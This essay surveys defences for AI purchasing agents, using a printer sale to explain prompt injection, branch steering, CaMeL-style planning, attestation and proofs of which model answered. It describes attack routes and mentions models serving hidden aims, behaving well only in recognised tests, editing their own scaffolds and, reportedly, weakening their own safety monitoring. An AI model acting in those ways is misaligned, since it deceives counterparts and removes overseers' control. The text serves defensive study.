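A check written in ordinary code can still depend on a fact that a model supplies. For example, `courier_confirms` has a model read the courier's email. The program tests the result every time, but if the model falsely reports a failed delivery, the program never reaches the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering* when an outsider causes the false report by showing the model misleading content. The model's answer then sends the program down a branch written for a different situation.

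Sometimes every step passes its check, but the steps together produce a result that the checks should have prevented. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to email outsiders. It can email the documents to outsiders without exceeding either permission. In the printer deal, the buyer's agent might have permission to redirect parcels in transit. If it did so after the seller had shipped the printer, the buyer would have the printer, but the courier would never confirm delivery to the address on the order.

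The model may also be able to change what governs its later runs, such as the notes that `run` carries from one deal to the next. An agent with a file-editing tool might be able to change its prompt, spending limit or code too.

Some of these gaps are much harder to find than others. The seller can see a model call in the payment function at once, but has to consider all the agent's tools together to find a harmful combination. The code may not show whether the model can edit the scaffold, since that often depends on file permissions on the operator's server.

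### Errors, manipulation and aims

The same wrong output can have different causes. If the model wrongly reports that the printer never arrived, it may have misread the courier's email. A rival seller may have planted a misleading sentence on a web page that the agent read. Or the model may be withholding the money to serve its operator or some aim of its own.

Errors are unintentional, so tests on ordinary orders show roughly how often they happen. Simplifying the question or allowing a second attempt makes them rarer.

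Such tests reveal little about manipulation, because an attacker looks for the unusual input that works. The most studied kind of manipulation is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows an outsider's instructions contained in text it reads as part of its task. The remedy is to keep outsiders' text away from the decisions it could influence.

That doesn't help against a model that pursues its own aim or its operator's. Such a model needs no planted instruction, and it may behave well in any test it recognises, so only limits that apply to every output can restrain it. If the aim is the operator's, the operator can also remove those limits, so the seller needs proof of which code is running.

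It can be hard to tell afterwards which cause was responsible. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, and it had no satisfying explanation.

Most of the security designs below are meant to protect an agent's owner from manipulation by outsiders. In the printer deal, the seller is one of those outsiders, so the buyer's designers treat its messages as possible attacks. A restriction on the buyer's model helps the seller only if it also prevents something the seller fears. Tests that assume the model is already hostile are the most useful to a counterpart, because a limit that passes them works regardless of why the model is hostile.

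### Taking facts and permissions away from the model

If the model could falsify a fact, the scaffold can get it from another source, as when `courier_confirms` uses the courier's own records. The seller then has to trust the courier, which it already does when it hands over the printer. But some facts, such as whether a used printer is in good condition, aren't recorded in any database.

Where a model has to supply a value, the scaffold can restrict that value to a narrow type. For example, it can offer the model two answers, "release" and "withhold", and ask again if it gets anything else, which would fix the case where "Release." with a capital letter counted as a refusal. A yes-or-no answer also can't carry a planted instruction into the next step. However, the scaffold would still accept a false "no", so a narrow type protects the seller only if every value the type allows is acceptable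 to the seller.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an even stricter design, the action selector. The model translates a request into one or more predefined tool calls and never receives their output, so nothing in the results can influence it. An agent built this way could place an order but couldn't negotiate the price, because it would have no access to the seller's replies.

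Permission checks work best outside the agent's reach. Red Hat points out that an agent may be able to write its own script to replace a missing tool, and that the script could use any of the operator's passwords the agent holds.

In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a separate program called the executor holds those credentials, and the agent can only propose actions. A trusted gateway adds the requester's identity and session, writes out the complete request in a fixed form and computes a cryptographic code from it. If the policy allows the request, the approval applies only to that code. The executor recomputes the code and checks that the approval is recent and unused before acting. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the codes no longer match and the executor refuses.

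Ma and Schmid tested the executor with 29 requests, assuming that everything on the agent's side was hostile. It refused all 25 illegitimate requests and carried out the four legitimate ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in what agents read during office, chat, banking and travel tasks, four of 629 attacks succeeded. All four used actions that the policy allowed, three with the wrong person or missing context and one on the wrong object. Moving the checks outside the agent therefore enforced the policy, but the model could still choose badly among the actions it allowed.

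Muruaga's design addresses harmful combinations of actions. A program outside the model records which types of action the agent has taken in a session and refuses any request that would complete a pair on its list of forbidden combinations. If every forbidden result requires both actions in at least one listed pair, no series of approved actions can produce such a result.

The guarantee depends on the list being complete. The complete list stopped all 544 simulated attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. The record also covers only one session, and a list of combinations can't stop a single harmful action that the agent has permission to take. In the same benchmark, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded.

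Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into 609 AgentDojo runs, so that the test of the design did not depend on whether a model could be fooled. With all the checks in place, including one that compares actions with the declared task, 18 attacks succeeded. Fourteen of them used a type of action that the task required.

The buyer's operator could rule out the trick with the delivery address by forbidding the agent to combine "order goods" with "redirect a parcel". But a list of forbidden pairs can't ensure that the agent pays.

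### Scaffolds that change themselves

*Demystifying Agent Harness* reports that some scaffolds, such as Hermes, generate new skills as they work. A skill is a stored instruction or script that later runs can load. Suppose the buyer's agent stores the skill "hold payments to new sellers for manual review" after one bad experience. The next seller deals with an agent that behaves differently, although nobody has edited the repository.

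When a model writes a skill, it can make an inspection out of date while the published code remains accurate, so comparing versions won't reveal the new skill. An ordinary update also makes an inspection out of date, but it changes the version number, and the seller can ask for the new code. To find new skills, the seller would have to inspect everything the agent has stored, and again after each run. Even then, the seller couldn't be sure how the hidden model would interpret a skill written in English.

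How much of an inspection goes out of date depends on what the model can write. If it can write only notes and prompts, the seller's expectations about the model's choices go out of date, but the binding rules still hold, so `settle` rejects a price of 620 whatever the notes contain. If the model can store scripts that run with the scaffold's own permissions, the seller can rely only on checks outside the scaffold. If the model can edit the scaffold, an inspection may not stay valid beyond the current run.

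An inspection of a rule stays valid as long as the model can't write to the rule's code, its settings or the data it checks. `LIMIT = 500` in a read-only file meets this condition. If the program reads the limit from the agent's notes, which the model can write to, the condition fails, even though the line comparing the price with the limit looks the same.

Making code read-only prevents the agent from fixing its own mistakes in that code or learning a better procedure. An operator can reduce this problem by letting the agent store skills for searching and negotiating while keeping the payment path read-only. The model then cannot change the payment path, but the operator still can.

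### CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), combines several of these remedies. A model writes a new program for each task and finishes it before any model reads text from outside. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls this pattern plan-then-execute. On its own, the pattern prevents planted text from adding steps to the plan, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* notes that such text can still change the inputs to the steps. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each input came from.

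If the buyer's agent used CaMeL, the program for one purchase might look like this:

```python
listing = read_listing("used printer")
price   = quarantined("What is the price?", listing, float)
account = quarantined("Which account should receive the money?", listing, str)
if price <= 500:
    pay(account, price)
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts that produce and run such a program:

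1. The *privileged model* receives the owner's request and a description of the tools, and writes the program. It never sees the listing.
2. The *interpreter*, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. Where the program needs to understand outside text, the interpreter calls the *quarantined model*. This model has no tools and can only return a value, here a number and a piece of text.
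4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before a sensitive tool runs, a *policy*, which is a short Python function, examines the call and the labels and then allows or refuses it.

A sentence planted in the listing can't add a second payment, because the program is already fixed. But it can make the quarantined model return the wrong account number, so the buyer needs a policy such as "pay only accounts that the owner supplied". The interpreter records that `account` came from the listing, so it blocks the payment under this policy. It also blocks payment to an honest seller, whose account number comes from the listing too.

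CaMeL provides two guarantees that hold for every model output. The tool calls follow one of the paths in the program, whatever the quarantined model returns. A sensitive tool also runs only if the policy allows the call, regardless of the program the privileged model writes. This second guarantee depends on correct labels, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter treats a value as trusted although untrusted data influenced it. CaMeL has no formal proof that would rule out such cases.

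Neither promise guarantees that the values are true, that the program does what the owner asked, or that anyone gets paid. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, which is an advantage for a counterpart who can't see the weights. But a seller who reads the interpreter and the policies learns only what the agent cannot do. Whether the agent pays depends on a program that a hidden model writes for each deal, so the seller would also have to see that program before shipping the printer.

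### How CaMeL performs on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times with each of two models. It completed 66 of 96 runs with its policies off and 36 of 96 with them on. The researchers also ran the tasks with planted attacks, though some of those runs didn't finish. In the finished runs, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 with them on.

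Fixing the program in advance therefore stopped nearly all the attacks, and the policies stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. But the test was fairly easy for CaMeL, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that a program written for the task would never include.

Other reruns also found low completion rates. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Garby and colleagues also cite a test in which CaMeL, with its policies on, completed 7 of the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack suite.

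Recent models resist these particular attacks fairly well on their own. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports no successful attacks in 949 attempts on an unprotected GPT-5.5, and a 1.5% success rate against Claude Fable 5. It also warns that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL benefits a counterpart because its limits still hold if the operator switches to a weaker or less honest model, as long as the operator doesn't change the interpreter or policies.

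### Successors that check more

CaMeL's policies can block an action but can't require one. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs, and its rules can require that something eventually happens. It maps every path the program could take and passes the map to a model checker, a tool that tests whether a logical formula holds on every path. One rule they tested requires an agent that opens a security ticket to later resolve or escalate it.

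The seller's main concern has the same form:

AG(*delivery recorded* ⇒ AF *payment made*)

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path from here". If the program records the delivery, then calls a model to decide whether to pay, and pays only if the answer is yes, one path ends without payment. The checker rejects the program and reports that path, and the privileged model can use the report to write a better program. A seller who received the program could run the same check before shipping.

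Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty versions of a security procedure, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this because they had chosen mostly rules that CaMeL's policies can't express. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe programs because it doesn't work out how often a loop will run. It also shows only that the program reaches the line that requests a payment, not that the bank carries it out.

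Peters-Gill and colleagues found another problem in agents made up of several agents: CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one passes work to another, even if each of them runs CaMeL. The first agent treats a piece of text as untrusted but includes it in its instructions to the next agent, whose privileged model reads those instructions as trusted. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents lacks the guarantee if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

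Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handover one channel for the instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and another for data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The proof covers hierarchies, in which each agent takes instructions from the one above. Buyer and seller are equals, a case Peters-Gill and colleagues leave for future work. Their principle still suggests that the buyer's agent should treat everything the seller writes as data.

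Garby and colleagues replaced CaMeL's restricted Python with a small language designed to track information. They proved its security theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Roughly, the theorem is that untrusted data can't affect what the agent does with a protected tool, or how likely it is to do it, except by preventing the program from finishing. This holds for any program a model writes in the language, as long as the program never uses the `endorse` command to declare untrusted data trustworthy.

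The exception for unfinished programs matters a great deal to a seller who has shipped a printer and is waiting for payment, but little to an owner who fears theft, because a program that stops sends no money.

Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues built in this language, completed 31 to 36 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, depending on the model. CaMeL without its policies completed a similar number. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both in a task that required the agent to follow payment instructions in a file. Removing `endorse` reduced the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, and a rule based on the text's source cannot distinguish a genuine invoice from a false one in the same file.

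Fixing a plan in advance is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan has to anticipate whatever might appear there. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. An unrestricted agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 automatically graded tasks. The restricted version completed 31 of these on its first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

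A program with 40 branches also has more permitted paths that a false observation can trigger. Foerster and colleagues checked the model's reports against the page's code and against a second model, but neither method reliably prevented branch steering. A counterpart would have to read four times as much code and would get weaker assurance from it.

### What the restrictions cost

The tests by Garby, Peters-Gill, Ma and Schmid, and Muruaga used different tasks and models, so they give only a rough idea of how many tasks an agent fails to complete because of such restrictions.

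| Restriction | Test | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's policies, compared with CaMeL without them | Banking tasks, two models | −31 points |
| CaMeL without policies, in each of several agents | Industrial tasks, five models | −22 points on average, −13 for the two strongest models |
| multi-CaMeL's separate channels, in addition | Same industrial tasks | −3 points on average, −1 for the two strongest models |
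| SecureClaw | AgentDojo without attacks, GPT-4o-mini | −9 points |
| Muruaga's checks | AgentDojo under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −14 points, or −9 if a person can approve risky actions |

Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failures in their tests to programs that fixed their plan too early. Sometimes an agent can tell that it needs another step only after a tool returns its result, and an agent with a fixed program can't add one. Better models anticipate more of these cases, which may be why the two strongest models lost less.

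Policies cause a different kind of failure, which better planning may not fix. A policy that blocks account numbers taken from a listing will block them however well the model planned the purchase. Each of the two models that Garby and colleagues tried with CaMeL's policies completed 18 of 48 runs. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, CaMeL and CaMeLoT each blocked 17 of 97 harmless tasks.

These drawbacks come from restricting a general assistant that has to handle whatever its owner asks. Constraining a single payment is far easier, because the operator knows in advance which facts matter and which action should follow.

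### The buyer's agent without a model call

The buyer's operator could take the model out of the payment decision like this:

```python
LIMIT = 500

def accept(order):                         # before the seller ships
    if order.price > LIMIT or not set_aside(order.price):
        return "refuse"
    record_accepted(order)                 # permanent record
    return "accepted"

def on_courier_notice(notice):             # started by the courier's system
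    if not signed_by_courier(notice):
        return "ignore"
    order = accepted_order(notice.order_id)
    if notice.status == "delivered" and not paid(order):
        pay(order.seller, order.price)     # from the money set aside
```

The model still searches for printers, negotiates and decides whether to call `accept`, but it has no part in the payment after that. If `accept` has returned "accepted" and the courier has sent a signed notice of delivery for that order, the seller receives the agreed price exactly once, whatever the model outputs. An honest seller's chance of payment rises from an unknown *p* to 1, and the seller's expected payoff rises from 3*p* − 1 to 2.

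The guarantee also depends on closing the other gaps. The delivery notice has to come from the courier, not from a model's reading of an email. The agent must have no tool that redirects the parcel, edits the record or spends the money that `accept` has set aside. Both functions, and the ones they call, have to be in files the model can't change. The seller also needs evidence that the operator is running this code.

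In exchange, the buyer gives up the judgement that the old instruction asked for, which was to release the money "if the seller has dealt fairly". The new code pays even if the box contains scrap, another buyer reports the seller as a fraud while the parcel is on its way, or the printer arrives three weeks late. If a share *s* of sellers sends scrap, the buyer's average payoff is 2(1 − *s*) − *s* = 2 − 3*s*, which is negative once *s* exceeds two thirds. A seller that maximises its payoff will always send scrap to a buyer with this code.

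The buyer loses less than this suggests. Nobody opens the box before payment, so the model could only have judged the seller by the seller's messages and reputation, and it can still do that before calling `accept`. It can refuse then for any reason without harming the seller, who hasn't shipped anything yet.

The buyer can avoid paying for scrap by changing what counts as delivery. If the courier scans the printer's serial number when collecting it, and the signed notice includes that number, the code can check that it matches the order before paying. Sending scrap then earns the seller 0 instead of 3, while sending the printer earns 2. The payment now depends on what the seller does, as cooperation requires, and still involves no model call. However, a matching serial number doesn't prove that the printer works.

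For faults that no scanner detects, the operator could give the model back a limited role. After delivery, the model could propose a deduction for damage, and the code could cap it at 10% of the price and treat a missing or unreadable answer as zero. The buyer could then deduct something for a cracked paper tray again. For the printer priced at 400, the seller would know before shipping that it would receive at least 360, even if the model always claimed the maximum.

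## Proving that the published code is the code that runs

The seller can count on those 360 only if the buyer's operator runs the code it published. The operator could publish `accept` and `on_courier_notice` while a different program handles the money. It could also run the published code until the seller has checked it, then replace it once the printer has shipped. This is an old objection to cooperation through readable code, and Tennenholtz's model avoids it by assuming that the published code is the code that runs.

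A signed statement from the operator that it runs the published version doesn't help much. As Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a signed receipt comes from the same party whose cheating the reader wants to detect. Handing over a copy of the agent has the same flaw, because the seller can't tell whether that copy is the one that will act. The seller needs evidence from something the operator doesn't control.

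### Remote attestation step by step

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor or server that runs code the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. Phones use them to guard fingerprint data and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". *Remote attestation* is a signed statement from such an environment that identifies the code it has loaded. The statement identifies the code by its *hash*, a short number computed from a file. Changing any character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

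Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure for a public program *f* that takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s* and produces an output *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*):

1. The operator loads *f* into the protected environment. As it loads, the hardware computes a hash of the program, called the measurement *m*.
2. The program runs and produces *r*. It also computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the input to the output.
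3. The program requests an attestation. The hardware puts *m* and *d* into a document and signs it with a key the operator can't read.
4. The reader checks the signature against the certificate that the hardware platform publishes. It compares *m* with a hash it has computed from the public source, and *d* with a hash of the input it sent and the output it received.

In the printer deal, *x* would be the seller's offer at 400 and *r* the answer "accepted". If the operator changed one line of `accept`, *m* would no longer match, and if it altered the answer on the way out, *d* wouldn't match. The hardware doesn't check whether *d* is correct, but the seller can see in the source code that the program computes it correctly, and *m* shows that this source is what ran.

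The operator could still send a genuine document from last week, when it was running honest code. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) includes a check for this, in which the reader first sends a random number that the signed document has to contain. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has published an architecture for remote attestation and a format for the signed documents. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) applies that architecture to records of agents' actions.

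### Rebuilding the program

The seller reads source code, but the hardware hashes the program that a compiler and packaging tools make from it. Two people who build the same source often get slightly different files, because the tools insert the date, a folder name or a newer version of some library. The hashes then differ completely, and the seller can't tell from them whether the cause is a harmless date or a rewritten payment rule.

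Attestation to outsiders therefore needs a *reproducible build*, a recipe that produces the same file, byte for byte, on anyone's machine. The recipe has to cover more than the agent's own code. In Jin and colleagues' system, the measured file contains a small Linux kernel, Python, Node.js, other libraries and a start-up script. The last step is to compute the measurement a reader should expect, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one kind of protected environment, lists a public program that does this.

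Anyone can rebuild a popular scaffold and publish its hash, so a seller doesn't have to do this work alone. But every update changes the hash, and scaffolds such as Hermes change many times a day. An operator who wants outsiders to check its agent has to stay on one version for a while, or at least keep the payment code in a separate program that rarely changes.

### A public wrapper around a private agent

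Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for operators who want to keep their agents private. A *guardrail* uses fixed rules or a second model to screen an agent's inputs, outputs or tool use. Their system puts the guardrail in a public wrapper program, which passes on everything that enters or leaves the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper as it loads. The wrapper takes in the private agent only after that, as the secret input *s*, so the agent isn't part of the hash and outsiders never see it.

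The researchers built the system for OpenClaw agents, using GPT-5.1 as the model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the protected environment. OpenClaw could reach a model only through a small server inside the environment, which applied the guardrail. The researchers also ran the agent as a bot on the messaging service Telegram, where people could ask it to attest its advice. In this version, the agent itself requests the attestation, and the document covers its reply but not the question. A seller would need both, since a reply of "accepted" doesn't show which offer was accepted.

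Jin and colleagues tested the checks by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 trials and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification caught every change. These results follow almost directly from how hashes and signatures work, so they mainly show that the implementation is sound. In these tests, the researchers did not try to break into the protected environment or get a bad reply past the guardrail.

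Running inside the environment made guardrails and replies 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation added a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server that would otherwise be enough, mostly because the environment has to hold the whole system in memory. That comes to about $140 a month, which a company that regularly buys office equipment could afford.

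The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof that they had run. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for unsafe content, caught 54% of the unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged as unsafe were safe. Its F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.56 on unsafe text. A tool that checks facts by searching the web scored 0.76 on false claims and 0.67 on true ones. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof of execution as proof of safety. A malicious operator can also study the public guardrail and tune its agent's messages to get past it.

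The same wrapper is better used for ordinary code. The function `on_courier_notice` checks a signature and a status, so it has no error rate comparable to Llama Guard's. The buyer's operator could put its payment functions in the public wrapper and keep the agent that searches and negotiates private. But the private part must not be able to run commands inside the environment, because those commands could bypass the wrapper after the hardware had measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other text that cannot execute. This would seriously restrict OpenClaw, which normally lets its model write and run code.

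### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. If the payment function has a loophole, a valid attestation proves only that the code containing the loophole is running. Bicakci notes that when a public agency uses a model to score grant applications, attestation certifies that the right model and rubric processed the application, but not that the score was good. The gap between verifying a program and knowing how it will behave is even wider when a model makes the decision. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that verifying what an agent *is* cannot guarantee what it will do.

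A protected program also can't verify that the data it receives from outside is true. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish the integrity of a computation from the integrity of its data. For example, a protected program can establish that a delivery notice came from the courier's system, but not that the courier delivered the right box.

In the printer deal, the seller checks the code before shipping, but the payment is due days later. If the operator restarts the system with different code in between, the next attestation will contain a different measurement, but the seller will already have shipped the printer. The attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected environment. The operator could keep the attested program running there while another program outside it uses the same bank password to empty the account.

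Agents that pass work to other agents need a check at every step. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that the organisation receiving a request check what the calling agent is running. The caller's organisation records the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the prompt in the agent's identity token, and each request carries a signed report of the current set-up.

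Nguyen and Husain tested this kind of check in a simulation with five agent models. Without the check, the system never stopped an attack that swapped in another model, because the substitute did its job and nothing looked wrong. With the check, it stopped all of these attacks, as well as every attack that replaced an agent's prompt, compared with 27% of prompt attacks before. But the simulation compared the running set-up with the approved one inside a single process, so the design nearly guarantees a perfect score. In a real deployment, the report would come from the caller's own server, which could send a false one if someone had compromised it.

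More basically, the scheme does not protect a seller from a dishonest operator, because the buyer's organisation decides which model counts as approved and can approve one that never pays. It does protect an honest organisation's partners from an agent that someone has tampered with. In the simulation, agents further down a chain also received no new check of their set-up, and Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying delegation over several steps. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a proposal to put several agents in the same protected virtual machine and bind their measurements into a single identity. That could work for one company's agents, but buyers, sellers and couriers seem unlikely to put all their agents in one machine.

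Finally, all of this depends on the company that makes the hardware or runs the cloud. Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments, sometimes by inserting a device between the processor and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the secret behind the signing keys of one early generation of server chips. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that designers should plan for attackers with physical access. The buyer's operator has that access if the server is in its own office. A seller should therefore prefer a buyer whose agent runs at a large cloud provider, which has little reason to risk its reputation over the sale of a printer.

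### Which model gave the answer

Attested code often calls a model that runs somewhere else. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5.1 through an external API, and their content guardrail sent its queries to Llama Guard through a service called OpenRouter. The attested code determines which service it contacts and what it sends, and it can check that the service is genuine, but the service controls which model answers.

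This still helps the seller. If the measured code contains the provider's address and the model's exact name, the buyer's operator can't switch to a model that never pays without changing the hash. The seller then has to trust the provider instead of the operator, and the provider has no stake in who ends up with the 400.

Providers can save money by running a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. Some of these services may not be cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also change a model's output through undisclosed settings, such as the default prompt or how randomly the model picks words.

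A reader with an authentic copy of the model can compare its answers with the provider's to check whether the provider has substituted another model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses ordinary-looking questions, so that a provider can't easily recognise them and send them to the right model. Song notes that an earlier test of this sort fails when the provider substitutes another model in a fifth of cases or fewer. *API-TAIL* checks for individual answers that would be very unlikely from the advertised model, so it can detect lower rates of substitution.

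All these methods need a batch of answers. The buyer's function `settle` receives one word, "release" or "withhold", and any model can produce either. *One Token Is Enough* identifies models from one-token answers, but it relies on how often each answer comes up over many questions. If a provider swapped in a different model only for this decision, these methods would have just one answer to work with, which is too few to detect the swap.

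Other methods record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer. A checker then runs the model again and compares the fingerprints. According to Song, one such method, TOPLOC, uses only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). These methods work well for models whose weights are public, but a seller dealing with a closed model has neither the weights nor, usually, the private part of the prompt.

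The provider can also run the model itself in a protected environment and attest it. Microsoft offers such a service on its Azure cloud. According to Bicakci, the service's public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 processor in which the protection reduced output by only 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

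### Cryptographic proofs of a model's answer

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware maker. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short value that binds it to a specific set of weights, and later attaches a proof to an answer, showing that those weights produced it. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered the cost prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. That November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which is fast enough for large models and hides the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles a 400-billion-parameter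 model at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. Solberg's own system, also called Sable, proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents.

Proving is fast and cheap enough for a single payment decision. If `settle` used Sable, the proof would add a minute and a half and 6.4 cents to a deal worth 400, after a delivery that took days. For the open loop `run`, with 40 model calls of the same length, proving every call would take one processor about an hour and cost about 2.56 dollars. That is still affordable, but negotiation would be very slow if a seller's agent had to wait for a proof of each reply. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model with Sable, and Song reports 71 to 93 times for FlashProve.

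The systems also prove somewhat different things. By default, FlashProve checks only the model's single most likely next token. That could suit a one-word answer, but not a model that reasons at length before answering. FlashProve also doesn't check random choices between words. Sable covers the whole reply, including random choices based on a number that the provider can't pick. However, it doesn't hide the weights well enough for closed models, and each proof is over 100 megabytes.

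Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the provider has to run this altered version. Sable's version gives the same most likely word as the original at 86.3% of positions. A seller who wants to test the buyer's model in advance should test the altered version.

Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking random samples of the computation that the provider actually ran. By default, it tolerates violations in just under half of the generated tokens. That would expose a provider that ran a cheaper model throughout, but it doesn't suit a payment decision. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then "release", a provider could change the last word and stay far below the limit.

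A proof about the model also covers only the model. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools report. The operator could also ask the model several times with slightly different prompts, then show the seller a valid proof of the one answer it liked. Preventing this takes an attested scaffold that composes the prompt and asks once. The last lines of `settle` could then read:

```python
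    prompt = INSTRUCTIONS + order.text + messages
    answer, proof = model(prompt)                      # asked once
    if answer == "withhold" and valid(proof, MODEL_ID, prompt, answer):
        return "withhold"
    return pay(order.seller, order.price)
```

This version withholds the money only if there is proof that the named model answered "withhold". If the operator swaps in a model that always gives that answer, the proof fails and the code pays, so the operator no longer gains from the swap that made every promise in `settle` worthless. With a time limit on the call, the code would also pay if no answer came. The named model might still decide to withhold, but the seller can estimate that risk before shipping by running a replica of the agent, as described earlier, and has good reason to expect that the same model will decide the real case.

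### Attesting what the agent does

Another approach monitors the agent's actions instead of its code. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for agents on shared research computers. It addresses prompt injection, for example through a data file, against an agent with valid credentials. Such an agent would still pass any identity check, and its program would be unchanged.

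The AEGIS system starts from a profile of what an agent's task requires, such as the files it may read, the addresses it may contact and the amount of data it may send. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's actions and sends a signed report every second. A central program compares the reports with the profile and can slow the agent down, suspend it or end its job. It also compares agents with one another, because one agent could leave secret data in a shared folder for another to send out.

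AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues tried, in three out of three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay mostly reflects the set-up, because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period. The system raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions. A version that relied on the profile alone, without a list of known attack patterns, missed one of the four attacks.

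With a profile, a counterpart doesn't have to understand the agent's code or know its model. But a profile has gaps, like any list of rules, and actions that fall in a gap raise no alarm. AEGIS also reacts only after a violation has begun. Half a second is fast enough to interrupt a large data theft, but a single bank transfer would already have gone through. And because the profile only limits what the agent does, it can't make the agent pay.

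The seller would also have to trust whoever runs the monitor. Li and colleagues assume that the research site controls the operating system and the monitor, and that the attacker doesn't. In the printer deal, the buyer's operator would control both. The operator could put the monitor inside a protected environment, where the seller could check the monitor's code by its hash and then rely on its reports. Attested code would then limit what the agent can do, and the monitor would record what the agent did within those limits.

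### What is in use

The underlying hardware is well established, but its use between agents is not. Allen and colleagues note that trusted computing already helps to build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, so people rely on it where money is at stake. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes FlashProve as a prototype, and the systems built specifically for agents are at a similar stage.

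| Method | What the counterpart can check | Whom it has to trust | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation of code | Which program the environment loaded | Hardware maker or cloud provider | In commercial use |
| Attested model service | Which model version answered | Hardware makers | In commercial use |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | That a public guardrail screened a reply | Cloud provider and outside model services | Prototype with a demonstration bot |
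| Agent Trust Infrastructure | That an agent matches what its owner approved | The agent's owner and its server | Released software, results from a simulation |
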